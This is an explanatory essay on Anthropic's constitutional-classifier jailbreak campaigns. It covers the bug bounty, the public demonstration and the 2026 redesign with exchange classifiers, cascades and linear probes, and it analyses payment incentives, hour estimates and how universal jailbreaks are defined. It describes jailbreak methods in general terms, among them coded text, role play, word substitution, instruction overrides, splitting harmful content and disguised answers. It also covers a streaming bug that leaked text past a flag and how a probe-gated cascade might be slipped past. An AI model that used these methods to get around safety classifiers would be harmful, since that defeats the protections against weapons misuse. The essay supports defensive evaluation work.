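In the bug bounty, the payment for a report rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. Paying by the question encourages people to submit partial successes, which helps the developer find weaknesses early. It also encourages them to work through the easy questions one at a time, with different wording for each, although the stated aim was a single strategy that worked on every question. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 to people who answered a survey about their hours.

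Feedback also changes how participants behave. For most of the bounty, participants learned which of their answers had reached the half-detail threshold, but not their scores, and could then resubmit once. The researchers describe the test as conservative because this help favoured the attackers. That is fair for finding a bypass, but the feedback was based on the rubric, so it also showed participants how to write answers that would score well on it.

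Anthropic offered no money when the public demonstration opened. Two days later, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. A prize for the first finder encourages speed but gives everyone else little reason to continue once somebody has won. Anthropic also paid the two people who had passed every question without winning either prize, bringing the total to $55,000.

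By the time of their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues had changed how they paid attackers. The maximum payment ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. For the two most recent systems, they paid more for universal attacks and less for those that answered only a few questions. They also added a 5% bonus for each additional answer that was at least three-quarters as detailed as the unguarded model's (seven points in the sourdough example). These incentives push attackers towards universal attacks, which the classifiers are meant to stop.

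The researchers replaced four of the eight questions at the same time and gave participants the old questions and their rubrics for practice. They say this improved the quality of submissions. Someone who has studied a few rubrics can presumably guess what earns points on the others, and it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from that.

### Counting the hours

Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' working hours from the system's usage logs. They divided time into equal blocks and counted a person as working for the whole of any block in which they sent at least one query. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the blocks. Someone who sends messages at 10:02, 10:04, 10:40 and 13:15 is counted as working for 15 minutes if blocks last five minutes, and for two hours if they last an hour.

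To choose the block length, the researchers surveyed 69 participants during the programme about their hours. They paid each participant $50 and told them clearly that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. The researchers then picked the length that brought the total from the logs closest to the total these participants had reported, and applied it to everyone. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours.

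Sixty-nine people is a small sample, so the researchers used a bootstrap, drawing many new samples at random from the existing one to see how much the estimate varies. To check whether the resulting intervals were trustworthy, they repeated a test 1,000 times. Each time, they split the 69 responses into groups of 45 and 24, fitted the block length on the larger group, and looked at whether the interval contained the hours that the smaller group had reported. The interval had to run from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the bootstrap estimates to be right 90% of the time. An ordinary 90% interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, would have been far too narrow.

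The corrected 90% interval ran from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and "over 3,000" comes from its lower end. Using the lower end is cautious about sampling error, but the interval doesn't account for survey respondents overstating their hours, which the researchers acknowledge is possible. If respondents had reported 1.5 times their true hours, the mean would fall to roughly 3,150 and the lower end to about 2,160.

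Scripts can also inflate the count of hours worked, because a program can send hundreds of messages while nobody is working. The researchers tested for this by excluding queries that arrived much faster than anyone had typed by hand, and the mean changed by less than 150 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues used the same method in 2026 but with five-minute blocks, so their hours may not be quite the same unit. They also give self-reported times for how long individual attackers took to find particular jailbreaks. Time to a first success is a different measure from a campaign's total hours, and it can be short even when hundreds of other people have failed. Davies used time to success when he compared models by how long his team needed to break them.

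### High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Since their campaigns differed in size, Cunningham and colleagues compared systems mainly by how often attackers found something serious. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of the eight target questions at half the detail of an unguarded model or better. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of these per thousand red-teaming queries:

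$$\text{discovery rate} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{high-risk vulnerabilities}}{\text{red-teaming queries}}$$

For their version of the older design with separate input and output classifiers, 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries gave a rate of about 0.019.

The number of failures per query is a fairer measure than a raw count, because a system that people attack for twice as long will usually yield more failures. But the rate weights all queries equally, so a participant who sends 100,000 small variations by script adds as much to the denominator as a thousand people who each write a hundred careful messages. A system that attracted more scripts would look more robust for that reason alone. The rate also counts an attack that gets answers to six questions the same as one that gets answers to all eight.

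The researchers excluded queries from anyone whose messages the classifiers had refused 5% of the time or less, since some people had apparently joined to use the model for free. This probably removes mostly harmless traffic, but it could also remove a very skilled attacker who seldom triggered the classifiers, which would make the rate slightly too high.

The new questions and larger prizes introduced partway through also complicate comparisons between the older and newer systems. The prizes and practice rubrics should have helped the attackers, so a lower rate under those conditions would be more impressive. But the new questions may have been harder.

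### Four tests for a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues' definition of a universal jailbreak requires success on only "the vast majority" of queries, but their bug bounty required answers to all ten. Cunningham and colleagues restate the definition as "a majority" but look for attacks that draw answers to all eight of their questions. They also use two standards for detail. In the abstract, they write that no attack drew answers to all eight questions "comparable in detail" to those of an undefended model. In the body, they report that no attack drew answers to all eight with even half that level of detail.

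A negative result is stronger when the bar is lower. If no attack reached half detail on all eight questions, then none reached full detail either, so the finding in the body implies the abstract's weaker claim. A universal jailbreak announced later with answers at 60% detail would contradict the finding in the body but not the abstract's wording.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) instead counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. FAR.AI's tests combine known techniques automatically, without paid participants, and estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak this way.

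| Test | Requests | Detail an answer needs | What makes an attack universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, bug bounty | Ten CBRN questions | Half the average unguarded score | One report answers all ten |
| Anthropic, public demonstration | Eight questions on chemical weapons | Enough overlap with an unguarded answer, in Claude's judgement | One strategy answers all eight, in Anthropic's judgement |
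| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Eight CBRN questions | Half the unguarded score in the body, "comparable" in the abstract | One attack answers all eight |
| Timm and colleagues, 2026 | Sets of harmful requests in five domains | The model complies with the request | Success on more than 75% in any one domain |

An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another. If an attack answered seven of Cunningham and colleagues' eight questions in full detail and failed completely on the last, they would record a high-risk vulnerability but could still report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI would call an attack universal if it had the same success rate, 87.5%, within one domain. An attack that answers six of the eight questions is also a high-risk vulnerability, but it would not be universal under FAR.AI's definition, which requires a success rate above 75%.

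Whether an attack counts as universal also depends on the breadth of the questions. An attack that unlocks every request about explosives and nothing else is universal under FAR.AI's rule, but it would fail Anthropic's 2026 test, whose eight questions covered several kinds of harm. The level of detail required matters too. An attack that drew half-detailed answers to all ten bounty questions would have counted as universal in the bounty, although a novice following those answers might get no further than the baker with answer A.

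Another disagreement is over how much an attacker may change the attack from one question to the next. In the public demonstration, four people passed every question and so obtained the information, which is presumably what a weapon maker would care about. Anthropic accepted one of their attacks as universal. It called another borderline, partly because the attacker had to rework it for some questions and feed in parts of the answer to pass the last one. It judged that the other two people's attacks did not meet its criteria.

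*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. It recommends that developers report in a standard form how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how the models perform after a bypass. Until developers do so, a claim of "no universal jailbreak" means little unless it comes with the number of questions, the pass mark and who did the grading.

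## The first two campaigns against constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's first campaign was a two-month private bug bounty in 2024, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. The second was a public demonstration that opened on 3 February 2025, the day Anthropic announced the result of the first. It ran for a week, and somebody found a universal jailbreak in that time. Attackers spent a broadly similar number of hours on each campaign, so effort alone doesn't explain the different results.

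### The private bounty

Sharma and colleagues chose the bounty's 405 participants from 800 applicants, mainly for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Most of those invited said they had jailbroken language models before. Some hunted software bugs full-time, but the group also included professors and keen beginners. Only 183 of them counted as active, meaning that they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. If those people did nearly all the work, the mean estimate of 4,720 total hours comes to about 26 hours each, or three hours a week, though a few probably did much more.

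Anthropic had built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. The researchers had chosen the ten target questions so that they could be shared without causing harm. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of red-teaming.

Participants sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, and nine answered more than six at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. A real attacker could use different jailbreaks for different questions, so the researchers also pooled each participant's reports. Even then, nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six questions.

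SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, reported that nobody had got Claude to answer more than five of the ten questions. That is true only of single reports at full detail. At half detail, nine reports contained answers to seven or more questions. These would roughly meet the standard for a high-risk vulnerability that Anthropic adopted in 2026 (more than five questions out of eight). However, many of the highest-scoring answers had exploited the rubric, so the nine reports were probably less serious than their scores suggest.

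Several well-known universal jailbreaks let users ask a model without classifiers for harmful content in plain words. Sharma and colleagues noticed that none of the successful attacks in the bounty worked this way. Most participants had to disguise their requests to get past the input classifier, and they tended to lose specifics as a result.

### What the 44% refusal rate means for the result

Anthropic could not have sold this system, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the bounty, told a reporter that the system often refused basic questions about biology and chemistry. The system was also expensive to run, because each classifier was as large as the model it guarded.

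The system in the bounty refused 44% of ordinary messages, which somewhat weakens the result, since a system that refused everything would have no jailbreaks at all. The bounty is good evidence that classifiers can hold off a few hundred motivated people when the developer doesn't mind how many harmless requests are blocked, but much weaker evidence about a system that people would want to use. The strictness probably also made the attackers' search harder, because they could learn little about what went wrong from a refusal when the system refused so many harmless messages too.

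### A near miss outside the classifiers

One report at first seemed to answer all ten questions. Anthropic investigated and found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but a deployment mistake let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. That is roughly a hundred English words, enough for a short list of ingredients and quantities.

A streaming system has to score each token before the user sees it. If the software releases text in batches, for example, or doesn't wait for the score, even a perfectly accurate classifier will flag dangerous text too late. Sharma and colleagues blamed the infrastructure and didn't count the report as a universal jailbreak. That is reasonable for judging whether the classifier can recognise dangerous text, but the attacker gets the text either way. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore describes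 the classifiers better than it describes the system participants were using.

Offline testing would probably have missed the error. The researchers' check for late stops cut stored answers at the exact token where the score crossed the threshold, which assumes that the deployed software stops there too. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need to test the classifiers and the surrounding infrastructure together. The bounty is good evidence for this, because participants attacked the running system and could benefit from a failure in any part of it.

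VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* mentions an interface bug that let some users move on to the next question without jailbreaking anything on the opening day of the public demonstration. The bug doesn't seem to have given anyone harmful information, but it could have spoiled the results if nobody had reported it.

### What each layer contributed

After the bounty, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random 10% of its prompts against four versions of the system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a typical answer from an unguarded model.

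| System | Attack success rate | Compared with the helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% | 100% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% | 88% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% | 13% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 3% |

The helpful-only model's rate is probably so low because it answered softened questions, while the researchers graded its answers against the original ones. The sample also came from everything participants had sent, not just their finished reports, so it presumably included many failed drafts and opening messages that could not have gotten a full answer from any model.

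About 84% of the sampled prompts were therefore harmless in effect regardless of the model's safeguards, so their failure can't be credited to the classifiers. The last column of the table is a fairer measure, and it shows that the full system cut successful attacks to about a thirtieth of the number against the helpful-only model. General strictness doesn't explain this reduction, because refusing 44% of messages at random would have lowered the success rate from 14% to only about 8%.

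It is harder to say which classifier did more. Adding the input classifier cut successes by a factor of seven, and adding the output classifier cut the remaining successes by a factor of four. But the output classifier's effect was measured only on attacks that the input classifier had missed, which were presumably harder to catch. If the researchers had added the output classifier first, it might have looked stronger.

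The improved classifiers, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, let through even fewer of the same attacks while refusing far less harmless traffic. But the comparison favours the newer system, because participants had spent two months adapting their prompts to the old classifiers and had never seen the new ones. The researchers warn that the results may not be fully representative for this reason. Finding out how well a less strict system would do required attacking it directly.

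### The public demonstration

Anthropic invited anyone to try to jailbreak a demonstration in which constitutional classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and participants had to get a detailed answer to each question before moving on to the next. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, posted the first question on his site, which was about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent. He put the question to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which answered it and added a disclaimer.

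According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. That averages to about 11 hours and nearly 900 interactions per person. The company's chart of results also shows exactly 339 people passing the first question, so the count seems to leave out anyone who tried and failed it.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Anthropic added prizes on the third day, and four participants passed all eight on the sixth and seventh days. The Decoder (2025) reported that Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, posted on 9 February that somebody had passed every level but no one had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the time the demonstration closed on 10 February, a pair working together had passed all eight questions with an attack that Anthropic judged to be universal.

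Another participant's attack was borderline. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two winners each used several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

The most successful attacks hid content in codes, set up role play, replaced dangerous words with harmless ones, or inserted instructions that overrode the intended ones. Anthropic already knew about all of these weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code. On the day the demonstration opened, Yuekang Li of the University of New South Wales warned in SecurityInfoWatch that a capable model might understand coded messages that a classifier would miss. Attackers still used codes to get past the output classifier, so training had evidently reduced this weakness but not eliminated it.

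HackerOne describes the findings as "fringe cases", though it is hard to call an attack that gets answers to every question in the test a fringe case. It also says the exercise confirmed where the safeguards still worked. The company ran the challenge and sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in presenting the result as a success for everyone.

### Why the outcomes differed

The two campaigns had different systems, participants and rules.

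| | Private bounty, 2024 | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Entry | 405 invited, 183 active | Open to anyone, 339 counted |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Estimated hours | 3,242 to 7,417 | About 3,700 |
| Harmless traffic refused | About 44% | Probably under 1% more than Claude alone |
| Feedback on answers | After submitting a report, with one retry for most of the programme | Immediate, as often as wanted |
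| Passed every question | Nobody | Four, one with a universal jailbreak |

The lower refusal rate is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference in results. The demonstration appears to have used classifiers like the improved ones for chemical weapons, which raised refusals on Claude.ai by only 0.38 percentage points. To reach that rate, Anthropic had to let through a lot of text that the bounty system would have blocked, and some of that leeway was bound to help attackers. But the improved classifiers had done better than the old ones on the sample of bounty prompts, so robustness may have fallen less than you would expect from the change in refusals.

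The bounty's classifiers covered several kinds of weapon, and an attacker needed one strategy that worked on all of them. The demonstration covered only chemical weapons, and a wording that works on one question is more likely to work on the next when both are in the same field. The demonstration also had two fewer questions. Participants could look up what the classifiers were meant to catch, because the research paper Anthropic released on the opening day lists all the forbidden and permitted topics for chemical weapons.

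Instant feedback must have helped participants in the demonstration a good deal. They could make a small change and check again within minutes, whereas bounty participants had to submit a report to learn which answers had passed, and for most of the programme could then try only once more.

Anthropic also kept the classifiers unchanged all week, so a partial solution found on the first day would still work on the sixth. This made the demonstration easier than attacking a live product, though it is less clear that the bounty differed in this respect.

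Finally, open entry let in people whom the bounty's organisers might have turned down or never heard of. Finding one rare success depends more on the best attacker's skill than on the average, and a larger pool is more likely to include a highly skilled attacker. The prizes may also have drawn in skilled attackers, since the first complete pass came three days after Anthropic announced them.

Any of these changes could have been decisive, but Anthropic made them all at once, so the two campaigns can't show which one was. Separating their effects would take a series of campaigns that changed one condition at a time, which would be expensive. Still, the bounty's negative result seems to have depended on conditions that a commercial service would not reproduce.

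### How much partial protection is worth

Anthropic took the demonstration as evidence that its classifiers can help reduce the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially alongside other safeguards. Mrinank Sharma, who led the research, had told the reporter on the opening day, "We're not saying the system is bulletproof." He argued that the useful question is how much effort a jailbreak takes, because one that takes enough effort will deter many people.

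That argument is weaker for universal jailbreaks, because only the first person has to put in the effort. If they publish the jailbreak, anyone can use it, even though others spent thousands of hours failing to find one. So deterrence works only if the developer notices a new jailbreak and fixes the weakness quickly. Anthropic says it would do this in normal service, but it deliberately didn't in the demonstration.

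Willison had objected to the bounty for the opposite reason. He was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because he thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal "concerning gaps" in the protection. The research paper does report the partial successes, but Anthropic's announcement mentions only that nobody had gotten the model to answer all ten questions. In May 2025 Willison wrote about prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or document hijacks an AI system that reads it. "In application security, 99% is a failing grade," he wrote. He wasn't discussing constitutional classifiers, but the same reasoning would make partial protection worth far less than full protection, because attackers will look for the 1% that works and use it repeatedly.

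Whether this holds for weapons depends largely on how many steps the attacker needs help with. The fuller version of Sharma and colleagues' step-by-step model gives attackers credit for partial answers. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. For an attacker who does as well as the best bounty participant, with full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise, the chance of completing any one step is

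$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

compared with 0.95 for someone using an unguarded model. The chance of finishing the whole process is 0.77 or 0.95 raised to the number of steps.

| Steps | Unguarded model | Best bounty participant | Share of the unguarded chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | about a third |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | about an eighth |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | about 1 in 70 |
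| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | about 1 in 36,000 |

The researchers simulated the 50-step case and reported a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. The 95% and 50% figures are guesses, so the exact values mean little, but the pattern partly supports both sides. In a fifty-step process, an attacker with partial answers has almost no chance of success, so Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks makes sense. In a five-step process, the same attacker keeps about a third of their chances, and Willison is right to call that a gap.

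The researchers think these assumptions favour the attacker, because they describe the best of more than a hundred people, who also had feedback that a criminal would lack. That was a fair reading of the bounty, but the pair who won the demonstration got detailed answers to every question they were set. For anyone with an attack like theirs, the table's column for an unguarded model applies. Anthropic then redesigned the classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues later reported that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system had produced no universal jailbreak.

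## The redesign with exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems while redesigning Anthropic's classifiers. The first was their own version of the older design, which checks the request and the answer separately. The second used a single classifier that reads both together. The third used a small classifier that passes suspicious conversations to a larger one, and the fourth replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. Paid attackers tried to break each system in turn. The second was harder to break than the first but cost 50% more to run, and the third and fourth were mainly meant to reduce that cost.

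### Answers that look harmless without the request

An output classifier that receives only the answer can miss harmful content when an attacker gets the guarded model to express it in innocent-looking terms. For example, the reply "the second one, and leave it overnight" could be about bread dough, wood glue or something dangerous. The input classifier can't make up for this, because it receives only the request and must predict what the answer will contain. Both can therefore give low scores to a conversation that anyone who read all of it would recognise as harmful.

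Anthropic sorts the attacks that still worked on the older design into two broad groups. Attacks in the first group split harmful material into pieces that look innocent separately, and those in the second get the model to disguise its answer. Training the classifiers on more disguises helps somewhat, but it can't supply the information a classifier misses when it sees only half of a conversation.

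These attacks also make the guarded model worse at science. Cunningham and colleagues found that its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one kind of attack and to 49% under another. Guessing on these four-option questions would score 25%, so the first attack left the model only about 7 points above chance, down from 49. Many of the weapons instructions a novice got from a model in that state would be wrong.

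This is somewhat reassuring, but the gap between 32.3% and 49% worries the researchers. Developers can't rely on the damage to the model's abilities as an extra safeguard, because it varies so much between attacks that attackers can probably find new ones that preserve more of what the model knows.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

An exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. In the second system, it replaced both old classifiers. Like the old output classifier, it scores the answer token by token as the guarded model writes.

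Per query, attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities less than half as often as in the older design. Refusals also fell, from 0.073% to 0.038% of production traffic. The classifier has more information to work with, so it can miss fewer attacks and wrongly refuse fewer users.

Refusals probably dropped because an exchange classifier evaluates the answer along with the question, while an input classifier has only the question. If a student asks about gas warfare, for example, the start of the answer can show that it is a history lesson. Cunningham and colleagues didn't isolate this effect, though, and other changes between the two systems may have contributed.

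The exchange classifier's main drawback was that it took 50% more computing than the two classifiers it replaced. Sharma and colleagues had estimated that the original pair added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, so a 50% increase would raise that to about 36%. Few companies would want to pay that much extra on every conversation when almost no conversations involve weapons.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

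The third system uses a cascade. The first classifier takes little compute and reads every conversation. It passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that takes more compute and makes the decision. The first was built from an internal Anthropic model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the second from Haiku 4.5.

A false alarm from the first classifier only uses a little extra computing, because the user never sees it. The developer can therefore set a threshold low enough to catch nearly anything odd, a threshold that would be unacceptable if every flag caused a refusal.

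The saving depends on the price of each stage and how often the first one escalates. Suppose that running the larger classifier on every conversation costs 1 unit per conversation, the smaller one costs a third of a unit, and 10% of conversations go on to the second stage. The average cost per conversation is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The cascade uses less than half as much compute as the larger classifier alone. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 total, or about 77%, because it processes everything. Halving the share of conversations it escalates would therefore save only about 12%.

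In practice, the third system used about a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier, a larger reduction than this arithmetic predicts. Cunningham and colleagues had also updated the classifiers and made them more efficient to run, which presumably explains the difference.

Unlike a single large classifier, a cascade can miss a harmful conversation that its large classifier would easily have caught, because the large classifier receives only what the small first stage flags. Red-teaming gave no sign that this made the system much easier to break, even though Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers catch more attacks. Attackers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier.

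### How the probe reads the guarded model

When a language model processes text, each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers for every token. These activations are the model's intermediate results, and the system would ordinarily use them once and throw them away. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe's raw score is

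$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$ and leaves the guarded model alone. A function called a sigmoid turns the raw score into a probability of harm. A raw score of 0 means 50%, and scores of −3 and 3 mean about 5% and 95%.

The probe needs little extra computation because it reads activations that the guarded model has already computed. For example, in a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, reading all of them takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about eight billion, or more than 20,000 times as many.

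Cunningham and colleagues tested the idea on a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers had tried to get information about CBRN weapons. They included only attackers whose attempts had never been in any classifier's training data, and set every threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat. A probe that read all of the model's layers let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost matched the one built from Haiku 4.5.

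This result should be treated with some caution. The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The researchers also note that the true success rates of attacks may be higher, because the test counted an attack as blocked if the system flagged it at any point, even if the attacker had already received something useful. And the attackers had presumably adapted their prompts to get past separate classifiers in systems without a probe, which would make the probe look better in the comparison.

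### Smoothing the scores

A probe scores every token, and a few tokens will get high scores for no good reason. Since one high score is enough to end an answer, the researchers average the raw scores over the most recent $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The probe averages its raw scores over a window of 16 tokens, about a dozen English words. Suppose fifteen tokens in a harmless answer have a raw score of −3 and one has a score of 5. Without smoothing, the probe would give a 99% probability of harm at that token and the system would cut off the answer. The average over the window is −2.5, which corresponds to about 8%, so the answer continues.

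Averaging slightly delays the detection of harmful text. If the raw scores jump from −3 to 5 when the text turns harmful and stay there, the average doesn't rise above zero until the seventh harmful token. A longer window would add to the delay and might dilute a short harmful passage so much that the probe missed it. Cunningham and colleagues found that windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and that more attacks got through when the window was much shorter or much longer.

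In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes the previous average and the latest score in fixed proportions. The two behave similarly, but with the moving average the system stores only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

### A loss that concentrates on the highest scores

As with the output classifier in Anthropic's first system, the training labels apply to whole exchanges, so a plain penalty at every token would punish the probe for giving a low score to a harmful answer's harmless introduction. The researchers deal with this by giving each token's penalty a weight:

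$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $y$ is the label for the whole exchange, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the same binary cross-entropy penalty as before. The weights come from a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and gives larger numbers larger shares. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax favours high-scoring tokens. A value close to 0 would count almost only the highest-scoring token, and a very large value would count all tokens almost equally. The researchers set $\tau$ to 1.

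The table shows the weights for two invented answers of four tokens, with scores that have already been smoothed.

| Token | Score in a harmful answer | Weight | Score in a harmless answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.03% | −4 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −4 | 0.03% | −4 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 12% | 2 | 99% |
| 4 | 4 | 88% | −4 | 0.2% |

The probe scored the harmful answer correctly, with low scores for the introduction and high scores once the dangerous content appeared. It made a mistake on the harmless answer, which the high score at the third token would have stopped. A plain average of the penalties wrongly gives the harmful answer the larger loss, 2.05 against 0.55 for the harmless one. The weighted loss is 0.03 for the harmful answer and 2.11 for the harmless one, so training corrects the mistake and preserves the correct scoring.

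The probe would still be penalized if it gave everything a low score. The weights always add up to 1, so if all four scores in the harmful answer were −4, the loss would be about 4.

Cunningham and colleagues also trained probes without one or both of these changes. Each change by itself let fewer attacks through, and the two together worked best. They trained on only about a quarter of the data they had for exchange classifiers, because adding more didn't improve the probe. This makes sense because the probe can only add up weighted activations, and it suggests that the probe's performance depends mostly on what the guarded model already represents.

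Each probe works for only one guarded model, since another model's activations would mean something different. A developer therefore has to train a new probe for each new model it releases. Training a probe is quick, and the researchers could train several at once on the same activations.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the probe and the separate classifiers miss different attacks by comparing how they ranked jailbreak attempts by suspiciousness. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier's less closely than the two separate classifiers' rankings matched each other, although all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two separate classifiers' scores helped only a little.

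The researchers chose the best mixture for each pair using the same attacks they reported results on, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. This probably doesn't matter much here, because an equal mixture of the probe and the classifier did nearly as well as the best one.

In the final system, the probe reads every conversation as the guarded model writes. When its score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and the system decides using a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

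$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks anything with a final score above zero (an invented threshold) and the probe gives a conversation a score of 3. The classifier would have to score it below about −3.7 for the answer to continue. Once a conversation has been escalated, the attacker therefore can't simply fool the classifier, because the probe's score still counts. But if an attack keeps the probe's score low enough, the classifier never runs on it.

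Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final answer. That may well be right, and the results of the last red-teaming round are consistent with it. But those attackers faced the probe and the classifier together, so the round doesn't show how long the probe would last against attackers targeting it.

Anthropic ran the final system in shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of what it received. The system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

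If the first stage uses almost no computing, the earlier arithmetic gives an average of 0.055 units per conversation instead of 0.43. That is a reduction of nearly eight times, close to the roughly eightfold reduction from the previous cascade that Cunningham and colleagues report. Their offline experiments showed a larger saving. On stored data, a probe and a classifier together used a hundredth of the computing that the classifier would have used alone, and still blocked more attacks. If only 5.5% of real conversations need the classifier, the saving over running it on every conversation is closer to a factor of 18.

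### Four rounds of attack

The researchers tested each system with paid attackers and measured its refusals on production traffic. They set the older design's computing at 100.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Relative computing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
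| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the redesign reduced computing is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced the number of successful attacks. The final system uses about a fortieth of the computing of the exchange classifier, a difference that chance in the red-teaming could not produce. The vulnerability rates rest on very few successes. One more success in the last round would have doubled its rate and made the final system look slightly worse than the two before it.

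The last round took an estimated 1,736 hours. Attackers needed 30 hours to find the system's only high-risk vulnerability, longer than any other system had lasted before its first. They averaged about 114 queries an hour, or nearly two a minute. That is too fast to devise a new attack each time, so many of the queries were probably small variations sent by script.

The third round introduced the new questions, larger prizes and practice rubrics, and attackers no longer had to use credits to send queries. The guarded models also changed between rounds, and a newer model may be better at refusing on its own.

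The final system refuses more harmless requests than the two before it, about 0.05% compared with 0.036% for the two-stage cascade. Anthropic's public summary reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original classifiers. That figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38-point rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues had reported, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The older design in the table refused 0.073% of production traffic, which is a closer comparison and gives a drop of slightly less than a third.

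Anthropic's summary also estimates that the new system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, based on traffic to Claude Opus 4, one of the company's larger and more expensive models. The classifier's cost would be a bigger share of the total for a cheaper model, such as Sonnet 4.5, which it guarded in the tests.

As in the 2024 bounty, the researchers found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks. A cascade has more parts than a single classifier, so it has more places where such bugs can occur.

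### Universal jailbreaks in each programme

The 2026 paper's claim that no attack got detailed answers to all eight questions applies only to the final system. Attackers had found universal jailbreaks in earlier rounds. Four broke the older design and took 27 hours on average to find. One broke the exchange classifier after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty found one for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

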